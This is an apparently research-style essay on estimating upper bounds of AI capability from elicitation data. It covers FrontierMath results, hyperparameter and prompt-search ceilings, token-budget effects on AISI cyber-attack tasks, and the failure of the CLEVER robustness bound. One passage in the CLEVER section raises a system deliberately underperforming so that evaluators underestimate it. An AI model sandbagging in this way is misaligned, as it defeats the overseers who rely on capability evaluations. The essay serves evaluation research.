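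Tier 4 shows that a pooled record can quickly stop being a useful limit. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including 11 of those 13 and 4 new ones. Most of its score therefore came from more reliably solving problems that some model had already solved, but the 4 new solutions took it past the combined record. After GPT-5.4, the combined total was 20 of 48.

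Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the correction then changed 12 problems and removed 7. On the corrected set, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a best score of 97.6% across reasoning efforts, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Every corrected Tier 4 problem therefore has a success probability above zero for at least one model, but these results don't show whether GPT-5 could solve them.

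Evidence about better elicitation has to come from testing the same model on the same problems, and there is little of it for GPT-5 on the original set. With a tenfold higher token limit, its score rose from 25% to 29%, but it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so part of the increase was probably chance. More attempts would not help much if the model made the same mistake each time. The person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem suspected that models were adopting a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. Prompting a model to prove every assumption might let it solve such a problem even after hundreds of ordinary attempts had failed.

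*Beyond Repeated Sampling* reports an experiment of this kind on its 1,000 unsolved problems. A smaller model trained to write hints produced about ten per problem, and the researchers divided the 128 attempts among them. The hints raised the share of problems the larger model solved in 128 attempts by 20.2 percentage points, to about 40%. Ten generic hints, such as working backwards from the result, added only 3.6 points. Hints that gave away the answer can explain little of the gain, since a check found them for just 3% of the problems. Some of the improvement may reflect the smaller model's own ability, because a version trained to answer directly solved 24.7% of the problems in 128 attempts. But the two models together did much better than either alone, and a pass@N curve for the larger model without hints could not have predicted this.

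## Ceilings estimated from the structure of the search

Fitting a tail or a pass@N curve uses only the scores, but evaluators sometimes also know how the attempts were generated. If the attempts are random settings of a few numerical controls, or prompts assembled from a pool of short instructions, the way the search works restricts how the best scores can behave. Researchers have used this to estimate ceilings for training settings and for prompts.

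### Random search over training settings

Training a model requires choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) and the batch size (how many examples each update uses). In random search, researchers draw each setting at random from a stated range, train a model, score it and repeat. Evaluators also have to choose these settings when they fine-tune a system to bring out a capability, and a bad learning rate can lead them to underestimate what the system can do.

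In 2019, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried. Given N recorded scores in ascending order, x₁ to x_N, the expected best of n random draws from them is

Σ xᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

An expected-maximum curve shows the expected best score from n draws, which helps to distinguish a better model from a longer search. If the recorded scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the expected best of two draws with replacement is 0.64. As n grows, the expected best approaches 0.7, the highest recorded score, but never exceeds it.

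Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, extrapolate past the best recorded score by using the geometry of the search. They start from the loss, a measure of error that is lower for better models. At the best settings the loss has stopped falling in every direction, so close to that point it forms a bowl. With a single setting x, a best value x* and a lowest loss α,

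loss ≈ α + ½λ(x − x*)²

where λ measures how sharply the bowl curves. The loss is at most y when x lies within √(2(y − α)/λ) of x*. If the search draws x evenly around that point, the chance of landing there is proportional to the square root of y − α. Each further setting that affects the loss adds a dimension and another square root. With γ such settings, the good region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to (y − α)^(γ/2), which gives

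P(loss ≤ y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Here β is the loss at which the probability would reach 1 if the bowl extended that far. Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. It can be smaller than the number of settings in the search because some settings barely affect the loss near the optimum.

This is a reflected generalized Pareto tail with shape ξ = −2/γ, so the tail shape has a geometric interpretation.

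| Effective settings, γ | Tail shape, ξ | Increase in runs needed to halve the distance to the best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | −1 | 2 times |
| 3 | −0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 8 | −0.25 | 16 times |

Knowing γ in advance would make the estimate of a ceiling much more precise. In the running example, the shape of −0.25 would correspond to eight effective settings. If the evaluators knew that number from the design of their search, they would have to estimate only the scale, and the standard error of the endpoint would fall from 0.042 to 0.014. Getting the same precision from more data alone would take nine times as many attempts. However, the evaluators would need a good reason to believe the number. Lourie and colleagues instead estimate γ from the same scores as α.

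### What noise does to the ceiling

Two training runs with identical settings usually give different scores, because the model's starting weights and the order of its training data are random. Lourie and colleagues model this by adding an error E to the noiseless loss Q:

observed loss = Q + E

The error E follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that the observed loss is at most y is the noiseless formula evaluated at y − E, averaged over the distribution of E. This gives the noisy quadratic distribution, which has four parameters: the best average loss α, the upper limit β, the effective number of hyperparameters γ and the noise σ.

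The noisy quadratic has no endpoint because its normally distributed error is unbounded. Its estimate of the ceiling is α, the average result at the best settings, which a lucky run can beat. Lourie and colleagues measured noise of about 0.12 percentage points in the error rate of one image classifier. With that much noise, the best of a hundred runs at the best settings would beat the average by about 0.3 points. The estimate should add an allowance for luck to α only if the developer can train many copies and keep the best.

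Their proof for the noiseless case assumes a smooth loss, a search that covers the area around the optimum evenly enough, and a single best point inside the search ranges. The result still holds with several equally good points, because the regions around them add up. If the best point lies on the edge of a range, the exponent changes because the loss is still falling there. The proof also assumes that every setting matters. In the experiments some settings never did, which is harmless if the loss is flat in those directions.

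### Testing the noisy quadratic

Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three cases: a 33-million-parameter language model trained from scratch, the language model DeBERTaV3 fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the image classifier ResNet18. They then fitted the noisy quadratic to the scores better than a threshold.

| Model | Settings varied | Share of runs within the fitted region |
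|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 5 | 57% |
| ResNet18 | 8 | 34% |

In all three cases the fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence bands around the observed scores. The model holds over a third to a half of the runs, so it can use far more of the data than a generic tail fit, which typically uses only about the top 5%, as in the running example. The share was sometimes smaller on other architectures, at 18% for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and 20% for the newer ConvNext Tiny.

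The researchers also tested the assumption about noise by retraining ResNet18 at eight settings, from very bad to the best, 128 times each. Scores followed a bell curve at all but the worst settings, and their spread was about the same at the best six settings.

To imitate a realistic budget, they then drew 48 of the 1,024 runs in each case and tried to predict from them the whole curve of best score against number of runs. The noisy quadratic's central estimates were little better than those from the raw scores, because an unrepresentative sample distorts both. Its confidence bands were much more useful. Without a model, 48 runs cannot rule out that several per cent of settings are far better than any tried, so the model-free bands were uninformative beyond eight runs. The noisy quadratic's bands remained informative past 48 runs and contained the true curve whenever the model-free bands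 did.

This is good evidence for forecasts of further random search, but weaker evidence for α itself. The researchers had no independent measure of the best attainable score to compare α with. They chose the thresholds by eye and showed one sample of 48 per case, with bands at only 80% confidence.

### How the structure changes with model size

With the same search ranges, γ was 2 for each of three image classifiers and 1 for both versions of DeBERTa, which raised the hope that evaluators could borrow it from a similar model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that γ is not stable across model sizes. In random searches on language models from 4 million to 268 million parameters, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew. The share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

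Changing γ by one greatly changes the number of runs a search needs. If 100 runs get within a certain distance of the best loss when γ is 2, getting equally close takes about 14 runs when γ is 1 and 858 when it is 3, ignoring noise. An evaluator who took γ from a smaller model would therefore tend to overestimate a larger one's remaining headroom. The exact values are uncertain because the fit did not allow γ to fall below 1, so an estimate of 1 may only mean that the fit reached this limit.

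The region where the noisy quadratic holds also depends on model size. Lourie and colleagues fitted only the best 7% or 8% of runs for the smallest models, and up to 50% for the largest. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the 867 runs is about 70. An evaluator with 48 runs would have had three or four in the region.

One variant of the language model is known to be harder to train. Its scores had a second peak at a worse loss, and the expected shape appeared only deeper in the tail. A small search might have found just the worse peak. Lourie and colleagues therefore use the fit to check the search. If the noisy quadratic doesn't appear, the search has probably missed the optimum.

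They had less success extrapolating from small models to large ones. A scaling law predicts loss from a model's size and amount of training data, and includes a constant for the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Laws fitted to separate samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes, agreed closely near the data but gave widely different constants. The endpoint problem therefore occurs even with a well-supported formula. They also tried to describe how the bowl changes with size, but none of their models captured the details.

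### Counting the prompt fragments nobody has found

Prompts have no obvious equivalent of a bowl, because small changes in wording don't lead smoothly to a best prompt. Spangher and colleagues instead break prompts into units, which are short instructions such as "no filler words" that change how well a model does a task. A prompt is a selection from a pool of units, and the ceiling depends on how many useful units are still missing from the pool.

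They collected units for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on six benchmarks. The units came from three sources, which they call samplers: suggestions from a language model, advice on the web, and changes that GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, had made during its own runs. Most of the units came from the language model's suggestions. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts, 60 of the 68 units came from this source and none came from the web.

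The units are noisier than their definition suggests. The software split each suggestion into sentences or bullet points and put every piece in the pool. It then measured only once whether adding each piece improved the starting prompt, so it did not confirm that the effect was real.

To estimate how many units remained unseen, the researchers used capture-recapture. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. If most of the animals in a new catch already carry tags from earlier catches, few are left to find. Here, a catch is a sampling run and a tagged animal is a unit that has turned up before. The estimated total is

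N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1))

where S is the number of distinct units seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

Suppose 120 draws produce 60 distinct units, of which 30 appear once and 14 appear twice. The estimated total is 60 + (30 × 29)/(2 × 15), or 89, so about 29 units remain unseen. The share of draws that produced a unit seen only once, 30/120 or 25%, estimates the chance that the next draw will produce a new unit.

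If each unit turns up λ times on average, the expected shares seen zero, one and two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so f₁²/(2f₂) estimates the number of units never seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen once and twice. The small corrections in the full formula reduce bias and avoid division by zero. If some units are much harder to find than others, the true number is larger than the estimate, so N is best read as a lower bound.

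The estimate also depends on when two pieces of text count as the same unit. In the example, suppose a stricter rule treats the two texts in ten of the 14 pairs as different instructions. There are now 70 distinct units, 50 seen once and four seen twice, and the estimate rises from 89 to 315. With loose matching, Spangher and colleagues estimated about 191 units for one benchmark and 550 for another, but with strict matching almost every draw was new and the supply looked endless.

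### From missing units to a missing score

A count of unseen units says nothing about their value. To estimate that, Spangher and colleagues ranked the units by individual benefit, added them to the prompt one at a time and recorded the score after each addition. They then fitted two curves to the score y after k units:

- a power law, y = a − bk^(−c)
- a saturating exponential, y = a − brᵏ, with r between 0 and 1

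Both level off at a, which serves as the ceiling, but the power law approaches it more slowly.

On LiveBench, the prompt with 32 units scored 0.658, and the estimated total was 369 units. The exponential curve gave a ceiling of 0.723, and the power law gave 0.778. The estimated headroom above 0.658 is therefore 0.065 or 0.12, depending on the curve, and the data hardly constrain that choice. The estimated total is at least as uncertain, with an interval from 37 to 369 units.

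Two other results weaken the LiveBench figure. When the researchers refitted the curves to keep the ceiling at or above every observed score, the best prompt in the sequence scored within 0.010 of it, so much of the apparent headroom may come from a poor score for the last prompt. Every unit also failed a final check on fresh questions, and the software kept the prompt it had started from.

The researchers backtested the curves by fitting the early part of each sequence and predicting the rest. They estimated the error at about 5% partway through a search. The power law's median score error across all six benchmarks was 0.018 for predictions one to three units ahead and 0.029 for nine or more. On LiveBench, it was 0.052 for predictions nine or more units ahead. But estimating the LiveBench ceiling requires extending the curve by at least 337 more units, far beyond any distance the backtest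 covered.

The power-law ceiling is also unsafe as an upper bound, despite its small median error. Later prompts exceeded it in 27% of the backtests, and in 55% of those on LiveBench, whereas a 95% bound should fail at most 5% of the time. Requiring the ceiling to be at least as high as the best observed score, and using at least eight points per fit, reduced the failure rate to 2.4% for predictions up to eight units ahead. On five of the six benchmarks, however, the corrected ceiling equals the best observed score, so the hundreds of units that capture-recapture estimates are missing don't raise it.

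The estimate rests on five assumptions, and Spangher and colleagues report how each one held up.

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The samplers can reach all the units of interest | For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 when Qwen3-8B proposed the units and 1,061 when a stronger model did |
| How often a unit turns up is a guide to its value | On HotpotQA, units seen once added 0.027 on average, and those seen at least three times added 0.004 |
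| Draws are interchangeable and would recur in a new sample | Leaving out one sampling run at a time gave HotpotQA totals from 159 to 498 |
| The tested combinations are typical in how units work together | No tested set gained more than the sum of its units' separate gains, but rarer combinations might |
| The score levels off as units accumulate | Both curves impose this, so the data cannot contradict it |

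The result for rare units is the most worrying for a safety claim. The curve assumes that later units add less and less, but the hardest units to find helped the most on four of the five benchmarks checked. Adding up the separate benefits of the unseen units does not correct for this, because the benefits of different units overlap heavily. Two hundred unseen units worth 0.027 each would add 5.4 to a score that cannot exceed 1.

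Spangher and colleagues also tried the generic approach. They fitted a Pareto tail to the values of the best units to see whether a rare unit might have an unusually large effect, but the fit broke down. A direct estimate of the endpoint of the prompt scores equaled the best observed score on every benchmark, so they dropped it. Their structural assumptions gave an answer where the tail fit gave none, so the answer comes largely from those assumptions.

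### What each ceiling covers

The training method has the better-tested structure, and the prompt method addresses a problem closer to everyday elicitation. Their ceilings refer to different quantities.

| | Training settings | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each draw | A random setting within fixed ranges | A short instruction from a declared sampler |
| Source of the structure | The geometry of a smooth optimum | Repeated sightings and a curve that levels off |
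| Ceiling | Best average score within the ranges | Best score from instructions the samplers would eventually supply |
| Left out | Other ranges, training data and model designs | Other samplers, and features such as tone that don't split into units |

A good fit inside the search space doesn't show whether better results exist outside it. In the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, the noisy quadratic fitted ConvNext Tiny's scores very well, and the best model in the search classified 74.9% of images correctly. With about a hundred runs in the fitted region and two effective settings, any estimate of the ceiling would have been close to that figure. But ConvNext Tiny's designers had reached 82.1% with a different training recipe. The search had used a recipe suited to ResNet18, which gave the larger ConvNext Tiny too little training.

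In a similar example from prompt search, GEPA's score on HotpotQA rose from about 0.40 to 0.53 and then 0.57 as its budget grew from 600 to 2,400 and then 16,700 model calls, so it appeared to be approaching a limit. Spangher and colleagues reached 0.643 with the same 16,700 calls by assembling units. Removing the units taken from GEPA made no significant difference, so the gain came from a different way of searching.

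Evaluators also can't escape the restriction by asking for the best score over all possible prompts, because on a benchmark with fixed answers, some prompt contains the answers and the ceiling is 100%. But they can check whether the search space is too narrow. For numerical settings, they can look at where the best runs fall and widen any range whose best values cluster near its edge. A pool of prompts has no such edge, so the nearest equivalent is to run a second, independent sampler and count how many of its useful units the first one missed.

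## Cases where later elicitation passed an earlier bound

The apparent limits for ConvNext Tiny and GEPA did not hold when somebody used a different method. Similarly, in tests of AI capability, a low score or a flat curve looked like the most a system could do until evaluators gave it more tokens, better tools or a different prompt. In most of these cases nobody published a statistical endpoint, but we can roughly estimate what it would have been.

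### Larger token budgets

Evaluators cap the tokens or turns in each attempt to keep tests affordable. For years the caps had little effect on results, because models lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from mistakes. In a study of models released up to November 2025, AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private cybersecurity tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own set. Both used software that condensed the earlier history so that the models could keep working.

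The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker with little money could have passed the earlier bound. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that the curves could shift with more data.

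Every attempt at the late-solved tasks had failed at 10 million tokens, so a statistical model that allows for impossible tasks would probably have classed them as impossible. The curve of success against token budget was more informative. AISI gives the example of an AI model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget added the same number of points, the score would be about 17% at 10 million tokens and still rising by more than five points per doubling. But the same line reaches 100% at about 400 billion tokens, so the trend can indicate that a score is too low but not where the gains will stop.

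AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar result on simulated networks. It tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at the lower budget, so a 59% gain would bring it to about 15.6. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the improvement.

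Larger budgets also helped outside cybersecurity. ARC Prize reported that o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark with limited compute and 88% with the limits lifted.

### When a curve counts as flat

A score that stops rising is better evidence of a ceiling than a single low score, but someone has to decide what counts as stopping. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each curve was still rising at the largest budget they tested. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, in percentage points, the rate at the cap is

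g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The value g is the gain over the last doubling of tokens, converted to points per tenfold increase. A curve is called flat if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

They applied the rule to six models on five benchmarks, with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the largest in common use to the largest they tested.

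| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six, depending on feedback |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
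| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

Older models leveled off on some tests. On FrontierMath, the curves for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 flattened earlier than those of their successors. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level. But on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, all ten models, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

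The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in tokens is much stricter than the data from a small benchmark can support. With five runs at each of 100 tasks, or 500 runs, one success in the last doubling of tokens adds 0.2 points, which counts as flat, and two add 0.4, which does not. The FrontierMath curves rest on only 12 problems and 60 runs, so a single success in the last doubling would add 1.7 points, and a curve counts as flat only if there were none. Even if the runs were independent, no successes in 60 would be compatible with a true gain of almost 5 points, or about 16 points per tenfold increase.

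Some curves also flattened because runs stopped early. The test software ended a run when a language model judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of runs ended this way and 6% used all their tokens. The flat curves therefore show that the models stopped finding new answers under this set-up, but not how they would have done if another prompt had kept them exploring. McFadyen and colleagues describe the plateaus as properties of their protocol for this reason.

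HealthBench scores barely rose with the length of a run, but spreading the same 10 million tokens over ten independent runs raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to 78%. For this comparison, a task counted as solved if its score passed the median. A tester who looked only at how scores changed with run length would have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

On FrontierMath, the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did better with a single run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs that shared the same total. Scores from repeated short runs can therefore level off below the score from one long run.

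### Two scores for o3-mini

OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved more than 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it used high reasoning effort and a Python tool. OpenAI called the figure provisional. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. The higher score came first, but anyone relying on Epoch's test alone would have estimated a score about a third as high as the one OpenAI reported.

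*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes three possible explanations from Epoch: OpenAI may have used a stronger internal scaffold, used more computing time, or tested a different set of problems from Epoch, which used the full benchmark. The post also reports a later comment from Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, that OpenAI had allowed far more reasoning time than ordinary users could get. The model often used this time to correct its own mistakes. A reader of the post added that OpenAI had probably tested its best internal version, while Epoch tested the public one.

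If so, the 11% was closer to what a member of the public could get from o3-mini in early 2025, and the 32% was closer to what OpenAI could get. A safety case about outside misuse might reasonably have used the lower figure, with some allowance for better scaffolds. A safety case that covered OpenAI's own staff, or anyone who stole the model, would have needed the higher one.

Repeated attempts might have given some warning. The post reports that o3-mini solved 20% of the problems in eight tries, apparently without the Python tool. If Epoch's 11% is a fair estimate for one try, the three doublings from one try to eight added 9 points in total. If each doubling added 0.73 times as much as the one before, the average ratio for GPT-5 on the same benchmark, the ceiling would be about 26%. With ChatGPT Agent's ratio of 0.83, it would be about 32%. The calculation is only a rough guide because it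 mixes two set-ups, but it shows that a plausible extrapolation could have fallen below a score OpenAI reached on the first attempt.

Both scores predate the June 2026 correction of FrontierMath, which also undermined the estimated ceiling for GPT-5. Wrong answer keys would have lowered both o3-mini scores, so these errors could explain the gap only if Epoch's set contained many more faulty problems than OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which further complicates the comparison.

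OpenAI's announcement includes a cleaner comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source scaffold, and 61% with an internal scaffold that gave it tools. OpenAI used the same subset of 477 problems for both scores. It described the 61% as "maximum capability elicitation", which can only mean the most its staff had managed to elicit.

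### Earlier examples

Better prompts produced similar jumps well before models could use tools. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, two sets of word problems. Many researchers had previously taken poor results on such problems as evidence that language models were bad at multi-step reasoning.

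An estimate from the original prompt would have depended on how the evaluator sampled answers. If the evaluator had always taken the model's most likely answer, every repeat would have been identical and added no information. With varied sampling, the model might sometimes have written out its reasoning unprompted, and pass@N might have risen well above 17.7%. But some of that rise would have come from lucky guesses, because the answers are short numbers.

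Meta's researchers reported low scores on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of security tests, and judged that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt the field. In Project Naptime (2024), Google's Project Zero security team gave models tools and let them reason over many steps. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. These are the best scores across models, so the earlier and later scores may come from different models. A tail fit to the old scores would have covered only models working without the tools.

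Palisade Research's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) is weaker evidence about elicitation, because part of the improvement it reports came from better models. Palisade solved 95% of the tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level security puzzles, using ordinary prompting, tools and several attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%, but the 29% came from Google's Gemini 1.0 models, and Palisade used newer models from OpenAI. The result does show that reaching 95% required no elaborate scaffold.

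### An extreme value estimate that failed

One well-documented failure involved a formal endpoint estimate. Image classifiers can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. An attack that finds such a change shows that the classifier is vulnerable at that distance from the original picture, but a failed attack does not show that it is safe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER, a method meant to estimate a distance within which no attack would succeed.

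Let g be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. The prediction changes to the rival when g falls to zero. If g cannot change by more than L per unit of distance anywhere near the picture, the prediction is safe for any change smaller than

g(original picture) / L

L, the steepest slope in the region, is hard to find. The researchers measured the slope at 1,024 random points near the picture, kept the largest value and repeated this 500 times. They fitted the Weibull type of limit distribution to the 500 maxima and took its endpoint as L. The reasoning is the same as for a capability ceiling, with slopes in place of scores. If the estimated endpoint is too low, the safe distance is too large and the classifier looks safer than it is.

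On nearly all the pictures, a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the Weibull curve. But a real lower limit can never exceed the size of a successful attack, and in the researchers' own results, CLEVER's distance sometimes did. This happened on up to 25% of pictures for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and on at most 4% for two other classifiers. Weng and colleagues noted that the violations for Inception-v3 were fairly small.

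*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes how to make CLEVER's error arbitrarily large. Suppose a classifier first rounds each input to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects its predictions, so the classifier remains easy to fool. But its output is constant within each level, so the slope is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zero slopes and rates the classifier as extremely robust.

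CLEVER's theory assumes that the slope is finite everywhere, which excludes sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep but finite ramp. For a classifier with a single input, if ramps cover one ten-millionth of the range, there is about a 95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss them, so the estimate is wrong even though the theory applies. Goodfellow added that rounding errors inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He cautioned that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as an actual bound.

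Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the method is for designers who can see inside their own network. They argued that such a designer can ignore the rounding step when calculating slopes, because rounding barely changes the input. They tested this on a 121-layer classifier with 100 images. With the nearest rival class as the target, the estimated safe distance was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. Compressing the images, which also hides slopes, gave 0.115.

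The reply deals with a mask the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that users could get reasonable estimates if they identified and removed whatever was hiding the slope. His objection about silent failures still applies, because a designer who doesn't know about a mask has no reason to correct for it. A capability evaluator faces the same problem if a system deliberately underperforms or a broken tool stops every run. The fitted tail may match the scores very well, but its endpoint will be too low.

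Later researchers checked CLEVER on networks small enough to calculate L exactly. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) reports the average errors:

| Estimate of L | Handwritten digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest slope in a random sample | 42% too low | 33% too low |
| CLEVER | 37% too low | 28% too high |

On the digits, extrapolation removed only about an eighth of the error in the sample maximum. An L that is 37% too low makes the safe distance 59% too large. On the synthetic data, CLEVER overestimated L, which is the safer error.

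*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports better average accuracy. The researchers tracked L while training very small networks with a single input, and CLEVER's average error was only about −1%. But at one point CLEVER gave an estimate of 127 when the true value was about 2.4. Training is random, so a real jump was possible, and only the exact calculation showed that the estimate was wrong. Evaluators of large AI systems have no exact calculation to compare with.

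### Newer models, and tests that ran out of hard tasks

Newer models also pass old scores, but this doesn't show that the earlier estimate was wrong for the earlier model. On AISI's 32-step network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is almost a sixfold increase with the same token budget, while a tenfold larger budget produced a gain of at most 59%. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

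McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between generations into three parts. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, newer models solved more tasks in at least two of five runs. They solved those tasks more consistently on five benchmarks, and showed a clear saving in tokens on only four. Despite the average improvement, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

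The effects of newer models and larger budgets are hard to separate completely, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who always used the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

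By early 2026, time-horizon tests also had too few hard tasks to put a useful upper limit on the best models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate, but the upper end of the 95% interval was 60 hours. The model solved more than 80% of the tasks, and there were only about a dozen that the best systems could not reliably solve.

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, an evaluator needs enough tasks on both sides of that length. Suppose only five tasks take longer than 16 hours and a model solves three of them. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At the low end, its horizon is probably below 16 hours, and at the high end, it could be several times longer. Repeating the same five tasks would show how reliably the model solves them, but not how it would do on other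 long tasks.

Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because skilled people have to complete them first to establish how long they take. If each task takes 32 hours, timing two people on each of 50 tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. Anthropic's own tests had also become too easy for Opus 4.6. To decide whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, the company asked 16 of its researchers, who judged that it could not. The methods for estimating an endpoint from scores do not apply to expert opinion of this kind.

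### Bounds that held

These cases overstate how often bounds fail, because a team that doubles a score with a new scaffold is more likely to publish than one that tries ten scaffolds and gains nothing. Nobody knows how many bounds held against a serious attempt to beat them, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

McFadyen and colleagues chose their benchmarks before seeing the results, so their main experiment is a better guide. Larger budgets added more than 11 points on two of five benchmarks and less than 1.5 points on the other three. By that count, the bounds from usual budgets held more often than they failed. But the usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already large, and the experiment less than doubled them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, so a bound based on 1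 million tokens would have failed on both.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) checked how many completed runs would still have succeeded under a lower budget. On Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive test of investigating security incidents, a larger budget and more tool use brought no meaningful improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1, at a lower cost than some other models' runs.

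AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a system can check its own work, for instance by running code, and least when feedback is weak. This would explain why budget-based bounds held on HealthBench but failed on cybersecurity tasks. It doesn't explain why scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 8 points without tools or feedback. The bounds that held also did so only against larger budgets, and HealthBench scores rose as soon as the researchers used parallel attempts.

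### What changed in each case

In the table, "same model" means the two scores come from the same system. Only rows with that label can show that an earlier score understated what the system could do.

| Case | Earlier or lower result | Later or higher result | What changed | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | About 8% of tasks unsolved with 10 million tokens | Solved with up to 50 million | Token budget | Yes |
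| AISI's simulated networks | Score with 10 million tokens | Up to 59% higher with 100 million | Token budget | Yes |
| o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | 88% | Compute limit | Yes |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 11% | 32% | Probably scaffold and reasoning time, perhaps the problem set | Uncertain |
| o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified | 39% | 61% | Scaffold and tools | Apparently |
| Step-by-step prompting on MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | One sentence in the prompt | Yes |
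| Naptime on CyberSecEval 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Tools and longer reasoning | Uncertain |
| InterCode-CTF | 29%, then 72% | 95% | Prompts, tools, attempts and newer models | No |
| CLEVER on Inception-v3 | Estimated safe distance | Known attack succeeded within it on up to 25% of pictures | Directed search instead of random sampling | Yes |

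## What methods not yet tried could add

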